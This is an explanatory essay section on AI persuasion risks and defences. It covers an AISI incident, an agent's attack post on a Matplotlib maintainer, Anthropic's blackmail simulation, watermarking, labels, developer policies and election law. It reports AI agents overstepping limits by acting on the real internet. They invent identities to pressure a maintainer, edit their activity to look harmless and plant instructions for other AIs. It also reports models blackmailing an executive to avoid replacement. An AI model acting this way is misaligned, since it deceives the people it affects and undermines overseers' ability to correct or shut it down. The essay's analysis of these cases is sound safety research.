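The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the clearest case of an AI system trying to manipulate people for its own purposes. It covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models worked as agents, able to take many steps on their own, such as running programs and using websites. Their task was to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but in ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

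Most of the actions were part of a sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people, and AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

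AISI told the agent to solve the exercise, but nobody told it to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI had made this more likely by allowing internet access, disabling the developers' filters against cyberattacks and not instructing the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed.

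AISI does not know how far the agent recognised that these people were real, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way. If it treated them as characters in the exercise, the incident is good evidence that a model can devise and carry out a deception, but much weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person.

The agent also looked for help from other AI systems. It left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. It also placed instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that manipulation might work better on AI systems than on people, because an attacker can steal a copy of a system and experiment on it until something works. A rogue AI might therefore get its first help from other AI systems that have access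 it lacks, in which case human suspicion would offer less protection.

### The agent that attacked a critic

Another attempt to pressure a maintainer happened in ordinary use. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project accepted contributions only from people, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database (2026). The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

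The agent's anonymous operator later described the project as a social experiment. As Shambaugh recounts in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

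The agent's standing instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this text, and the operator does not know when some of the combative lines appeared, so the agent may have partly rewritten the instructions. These are the operator's claims, and nobody has verified them.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He reports in an earlier post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. A person working alone is unlikely to have kept that up, but an operator could still have sent an instruction during that time. The most likely account is that a person set the task and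 a confrontational tone, and the agent chose to attack Shambaugh, who had obstructed it.

The attack did not get the code accepted. Shambaugh already knew how such agents worked and had time to reply the same day. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be so well prepared. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They may simply have agreed that a project should judge code on its merits, so this figure does not measure how many people the agent manipulated.

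Both agents put pressure on maintainers who hold no public office but control software that other people rely on. An attacker can find well-placed targets like these without reaching a head of state.

### Blackmail in a simulation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI models would make threats, giving 16 models from several developers access to the emails of an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.

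The researchers did not instruct the models to blackmail anyone, but they gave them a goal in the main version and built a scenario with few other ways to avoid replacement. Some models still resorted to blackmail in another version, where they faced replacement but had no conflicting goal. That version comes closest to the self-protection Bengio described. The high rates of blackmail do not show how often models would do it in ordinary use, where such a combination of motive and secret should be rare.

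The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it stated that it was a test. This is some evidence that the model was not just play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what causes its behaviour.

Blackmail requires little persuasive skill, because most of the pressure comes from the threat to reveal a secret. The experiment also could not show whether the blackmail would have worked, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might have given in, called the police or asked a colleague to switch the system off.

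### Users who wanted a model back

People may also protect a system that has not tried to recruit them. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

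The idea that people might protect an AI system out of sympathy or dependence had been part of the argument for years. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions Replika users who advised others to close the app when not using it, because their companion said it suffered when left alone. One of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios has companies using companion bots to turn the public against regulation by making people feel sorry for an AI that was "afraid" of modification. Bengio wrote that people who depend on an AI system's services might resist attempts to unplug it.

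The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that users' attachment can make a system harder to switch off, even if the system does nothing to encourage resistance. GPT-4o was in ordinary use, and its popularity is not evidence that it had a goal of its own or instructions to win defenders. Some users preferred its style or had built their work around it. OpenAI remained in control of the model, keeping it for about six more months and then removing it. A government trying to withdraw a dangerous model with millions of devoted users could face the same resistance with much less time to act.

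### Why persuasion may fall short of control

A chatbot that can shift an opinion by 13 points or add 21 pence to a small donation cannot necessarily persuade an engineer to risk prison. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people who were easily manipulated by strangers would have been at an evolutionary disadvantage, so there should be few simple ways to make someone act against their interests after a short conversation. Barnes also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the efforts of campaigns to change their minds.

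A system could instead look for the unusual people who are easily persuaded. Some people already send their savings to fraudsters or join cults, and averages hide them. In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to identify the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. This answers the objection about averages, but susceptible people may still have nothing the system needs.

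The time an AI spends with someone could matter more than its persuasive technique. Barnes argues that a lack of time for personal conversation severely limits existing persuasion, and that partners and friends probably influence people much more than canvassers do. An AI companion could spend hours a day with each user. Even if the effect of each conversation fades, as has been found with chatbots, the companion could renew it by bringing the user back before it wore off. But decades of marriage do not always lead people to adopt each other's politics, and none of the companion trials tested whether months of attachment make someone more willing to do something harmful.

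More practice might also improve an AI's technique. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour, more than 500 times the number that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model for persuasion. She admits that asking people for their views right after a conversation provides a poor training signal, because those views may not last or affect what they do. A system trying to sell products would get quick feedback, but it could learn how to turn an employee against an employer only by trying it on employees, some of whom would report it.

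People can also ask someone else for a second opinion. The maintainers worked in public, where others could see and question the arguments. Banks, laboratories and armies often require a second person to approve a dangerous action, so an AI would have to persuade two people who can talk to each other. It could try to make its target distrust everyone else, which is why Barnes defines powerful persuasion in terms of trust. But asking someone to keep a serious request secret gives them a reason to be suspicious.

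However, a request does not have to look serious. The criminals in Bengio's example would carry out a well-paid job without knowing that an AI was the client, and a courier delivering an ordinary parcel has no reason to consult anyone. This is probably the best answer to the objection about suspicion, but it relies on payment and concealment, not on changing beliefs, so how far a chatbot can shift opinion on a tax is almost irrelevant. The system would also need money, and none of the four cases above involved paying anyone.

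Finally, an AI that is good at hacking may not need to persuade people, because it can break into systems directly. Digital Health Insights contrasts the AISI incident with earlier ones, which it describes as machines attacking machines. *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly argues that once AI can plan strategically, manipulation becomes just one of the tools it might use to gain power. A rogue AI would be no less dangerous, but persuasion is less central to the danger than Bengio's paragraph suggests. The agent in AISI's tests turned to people when its technical plan required a person's approval, and stronger technical defences could make such cases more common.

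### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

There is little doubt that AI systems can reach people, since hundreds of millions use chatbots and agents have contacted strangers without being told to. There is also good evidence that models will sometimes deceive or threaten people to complete a task. It is less clear whether such attempts work when the stakes are high. Both maintainers resisted, the blackmailed executive was fictional, and the users who defended GPT-4o risked very little. History shows that a few people in the right places can do great damage, but the argument depends on such people doing it for a machine, knowingly or not.

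The argument is weaker on the AI's goals. AISI and MJ Rathbun's operator set ordinary tasks, and the agents found harmful ways to pursue them. No case here shows a deployed system with a lasting, hidden goal of its own. The argument doesn't depend entirely on such a goal, because an agent that treats a person's refusal as an obstacle can harm that person whatever its task is. But to gain power over society, an AI would have to keep pursuing the same aim across many conversations and after people had tried to correct it, which so far is an extrapolation from these cases.

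The idea that nobody would stop such a system in time is also extrapolation, though the record is only partly reassuring. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but they had been active since 25 July. Unusual network traffic triggered the alert, not a complaint from anyone an agent had tried to deceive. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Shambaugh and left the agent running for another six days.

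## Which defences work?

Suppose opponents of the flood-defence tax have three tools: a fake video of the mayor laughing at flooded homes, a chatbot that will argue against the tax with anyone, and 500 invented residents who complain about the cost in local groups. A defence can act on the content, the person who sees it, or the model that produces it, or it can work through the law. Few defences help against more than one of the tools.

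### Marking and detecting generated content

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, the software uses the preceding text to split the model's vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green pieces slightly more probable. Readers notice nothing. A detector that knows how to reproduce the split counts the green pieces and compares the total with the half that it would expect from unmarked text:

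z = (green pieces − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

T is the number of pieces, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| Text | Pieces | Green pieces | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article as generated | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| The same article after paraphrasing | 200 | 110 | 1.4 | About 1 in 11 |
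| Short comment as generated | 40 | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |

The watermark in the article is unmistakable unless someone rewrites the text. The comment is too short to judge, even if nobody has edited it, and fake residents mostly write short comments. A platform could raise the z-score to 6 by pooling ten comments from the same account, but only if the operator used a watermarked model and didn't change its wording.

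Watermarks for pictures, sound and video work similarly, by making small changes to the pixels or the sound wave. According to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Google adds its SynthID watermark to the output of all its generative products, and OpenAI has adopted it for generated media. Anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether it has the watermark.

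OpenAI also attaches a signed provenance record in a format called C2PA. The software computes a short code from the file's contents, then uses a secret key to sign that code and a note of how the file was made. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid record, but can easily remove one, for instance by taking a screenshot. Bernard notes that OpenAI concedes in its guidance that both kinds of signal can be removed.

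Open models are a bigger problem because someone who runs a model on their own computer controls the software around it and can often switch the watermark off. The files that still carry watermarks therefore tend to come from people who are careless or have nothing to hide. A watermark is good evidence that a file was generated, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

Detection software learns to recognise the traces that generation leaves behind, so it doesn't rely on cooperation from the generator's developer. It tends to do well on fakes like those it trained on and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower, depending on the medium, than on older test sets, using a standard measure of how well they separate real from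 fake. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Those fakes are now two years old, and a detector that could identify them reliably would face the same problem with the next generator.

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms, as human viewers do. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips, and one clip in 200 is fake. Out of 100,000 clips, it would catch 475 fakes and flag 995 genuine clips. A platform could use these flags to choose which clips a person should check, but deleting every flagged clip would remove about twice as many genuine clips as fakes.

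None of these tools can detect whether content is misleading. An old photograph of a worse flood, presented as last week's, would pass all of them. The Republican advertisement with the generated James Talarico disclosed its origin in the small print. And a voter who answers a call from a cloned voice can't use these tools to check it, because there is no file to upload.

### Do labels and warnings reduce the effect?

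People can believe a label saying that AI wrote a message and still be just as persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a policy argument written by AI. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

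Labels do seem to affect trust in a bare claim. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether or not they were true. The label may have mattered here and not in the other experiment because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas an argument contains reasons they can judge for themselves. A label that lowers trust in true and false headlines alike doesn't help people tell them apart, and one that leaves an argument's effect unchanged doesn't protect them from a persuasive chatbot.

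The Amsterdam researchers corrected their deepfakes only after people had watched them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested warnings given beforehand. In three experiments, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

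This is the best evidence so far that a fake can do damage even when people know it is fake, though the confessions came from people the participants had never heard of. Voters already have an opinion of a well-known politician, so a fake might sway them less. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes at Purdue University, said research suggests that disclaimers do not stop false advertisements from persuading voters.

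Labelling some content can also mislead people about content that has no label. Pennycook and colleagues reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found those without warnings more believable. Only about a quarter of the AI advertisements counted in the 2026 midterms had a disclaimer, so voters who relied on disclaimers to identify AI content would have assumed the rest were made without AI.

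Advance training, often called inoculation or prebunking, teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, and ran two of them as advertisements on YouTube (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better than a control group at identifying the technique in a sample headline. The gain is small, but a 90-second advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

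Researchers dispute whether such training makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to spot fake news and concluded that players had become more likely to call any news false, but little better at telling true from false. Training also works better against some threats than others. A resident who has learned to notice scapegoating might recognise it when a chatbot blames newcomers for the floods. But political chatbots persuade mainly by supplying large numbers of claims, and a lesson on emotional tricks would not help her check 25 claims in nine minutes.

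### What developers do about their own models

The most direct way to prevent unintended manipulation is to stop rewarding it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and the companion app Flourish let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, filters and added safety examples worked only partly, because training still rewarded the model for winning users' approval. Changing the reward can reduce engagement. In the 2022 simulation of recommender systems, the version that respected users' original preferences got about 30% less engagement than the one that maximised engagement over time, a loss that would matter to a company that relies on advertising.

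Deliberate misuse calls for other measures, and the leading developers disagree about which. Google's written policy goes furthest. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

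Google assesses how close a new frontier model is to the threshold before first releasing it externally. It also sets a lower alert level as a warning. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold is not numerical, so outsiders cannot tell whether a chatbot that moves opinion by 13 points is close to it. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

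Two of the framework's other provisions look weak for this risk. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with fewer safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. That is logical for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model at the manipulation threshold, partly because it considers "social defenses" against large-scale misuse viable. It does not list those defences, and if they include labels and public awareness, there is little evidence that those two work.

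The first, beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that experts disagreed about whether this was wise.

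In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. The document names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with election interference as an example. It divides hacking, weapons and loss of control into tiers of increasing danger, but sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

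There is a good argument for OpenAI's position. A request for a friendly comment about the cost of a flood wall looks innocent, and a covert campaign is visible only as a pattern across hundreds of accounts, which a test before release can't detect. But such a test could measure how far the model changes opinions, how often it uses manipulative cues without instructions, and whether it tells users what they want to hear. Monitoring after release can find these problems only once they have affected real users, as happened with GPT-4o.

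Anthropic also divides its commitments between two documents. According to its July 2026 transparency page, the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Harmful manipulation appears in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test using 600 prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The models did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried step by step to build an influence operation. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

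Those figures sound high, but an operator can try again. If each attempt independently has a 6% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

If a model fails 10% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, and an inappropriate response in the test may have given an operator only part of what they wanted. Anthropic also adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is in use, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some operators got far enough that the company had to stop them.

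Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. With safeguards, its newest models refused almost every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half, which no earlier model had done, though Anthropic believes they would still need substantial human direction. The refusals therefore now block many tasks the models could otherwise complete. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor in a new set of election conversations.

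All these results come from the company that sells the models and apply only to its own products. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, whose chatbot reportedly endorses candidates when asked. If Claude refuses a request, the operator can also switch to an open model, and a skilled user can remove all its safeguards.

### Persuasion that breaks no rule

Even if every developer removed manipulation from its models, opponents of the flood tax could still instruct a chatbot to argue against it using only true statements. The chatbot would cite the cost per household, the delays to a similar wall upstream and the engineer who doubts the design, but leave out the damage from the last flood. A fact-checker would find no false claim, and a filter for fear, guilt or false urgency would block nothing.

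This would probably work almost as well, since telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference on public policy in the DeepMind experiments, and false claims did not seem to make it more persuasive in the 2025 persuasion experiments.

Whether such a chatbot manipulates people depends partly on what it reveals about itself. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that relies on transparent goals as well as sound evidence. By that definition, a chatbot that makes true statements and says it speaks for the No campaign is persuading rationally, while one that makes the same statements but poses as a neutral adviser is not. Rules against manipulation could cover the second chatbot by requiring it to say whose case it is making, but any rule that covered the first would also outlaw campaign leaflets and barristers' speeches.

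Developers can at least make balance the default in a general assistant. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for treating opposing political views with equal depth, then sends it matched requests from each side and compares the answers. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Anthropic has published the method and data so that others can repeat the test. This default protects a resident who asks Claude about the tax, but it doesn't protect her from a campaign's own chatbot, which is built to take a side.

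### What the law forbids

The European Union has the broadest law on the subject. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a manipulative AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
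- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company can't escape by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The chatbot that brought up the resident's fear of her father drowning might well meet the first three conditions. But if she then votes for a €40-a-year tax that pays for a working flood wall, it is hard to say what significant harm she has suffered.

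Without the harm condition, the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. But the condition suits cases like an AI companion talking a user into hurting himself much better than it suits politics, where the loss to each voter is tiny. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. They note that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so tests before release can only use minor harms as a warning sign. A regulator who wanted proof of significant harm would therefore usually have to wait for it to happen.

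Article 50 requires disclosure rather than banning anything. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. These duties began to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year gave companies with generators already on the market until late 2026 to add the marks. Covert operators abroad will ignore the rules. Trials of labels suggest that operators who comply can remain just as persuasive.

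The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. This classification would cover a campaign's persuasive chatbot more directly than Article 5 does. However, the 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires advertisements to show who paid for them and whether they target particular groups, and it restricts the use of personal data for targeting. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. The regulation makes it harder to buy an audience for a deepfake or a campaign chatbot, but it does little to regulate an assistant's answer to a voter who asks for advice.

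The United States has no comparable federal law. Twenty-eight states have passed laws on AI in political advertisements, mostly requiring disclosure, according to a Public Citizen campaigner cited in the same Reuters report in The Straits Times. Many of these laws apply only to campaigns, so a supporter can post the same video without a disclaimer.

Laws that go further have run into the constitutional protection of free speech. In 2024, California passed one law prohibiting materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued, and X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later did too. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down both laws, holding that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted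 with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

American courts are especially reluctant to let governments decide which political statements are false, because officials could use that power against their critics. The First Amendment protects satire and many lies, and a restriction based on content must be the narrowest that achieves an important aim. California had exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. The judge preferred the traditional remedy of answering false speech with more speech.

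Evidence on deepfakes weakens that last argument but does not defeat it. Fact-checks did not repair the politicians' reputations in the Amsterdam experiment, and a recording released two days before a vote leaves little time to reply. But removing a video also takes time, and officials who hurry may remove real footage. A disclosure requirement is easier to defend in court than a ban, as long as the label is legible and leaves room for the message. However, of these remedies, disclosure has the least evidence of reducing persuasion.

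Narrow laws about conduct have held up better. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI voices. It fined Steve Kramer $6 million for arranging the calls with a falsified caller ID, a decision that did not require it to judge anyone's political opinions. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

### Matching defences to threats

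| Threat | Defence with the most support | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake from a major company's generator | Watermark and signed record | Editing can remove them, and viewers may be influenced anyway |
| Deepfake from an open model | Detection software followed by human checks | New generators and false alarms |
| Chatbot that argues with false claims | Training for accuracy | The operator can choose another model |
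| Chatbot that argues one side accurately | Disclosure of who is behind it | Not shown to reduce persuasion |
| Covert accounts | Refusal by the model, then investigation of patterns across accounts | Open models, and accounts that behave unlike one another |
| Assistant with a slight, constant slant | Repeated tests by outsiders | Finds the slant but can't correct it |
| Companion that uses a user's attachment | None tested against persuasion | – |

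Defences against deepfakes are the most developed, although the experiments give more reason to worry about conversations with chatbots. Software can mark, scan and trace a picture, but a conversation leaves nothing comparable to examine, and usually only the user and the company see it.

The most promising way to detect covert accounts is to look for signs that are expensive to disguise. A model can vary the wording of 500 complaints about the flood tax, but the accounts still need email addresses, phone numbers and internet connections, and someone has to pay for them. A council can also contact a sample of the people who wrote to it, as the air quality agency's staff did in California. Neither check depends on recognising AI text, so better models do not make them obsolete. Both also burden honest people. For example, a platform that demands proof of identity will exclude some residents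 with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs, as they did with conspiracy theories, but the resident would have to start that conversation herself. Correction would not help against a case made entirely of true statements, where she needs to hear the other side. An assistant could offer the best opposing argument after every one-sided conversation, or a campaign's chatbot could be required to link to its opponent's. Researchers could easily test either measure the way they measured persuasion, by randomly assigning some people to see the opposing argument or link and asking everyone for their opinion a month later.
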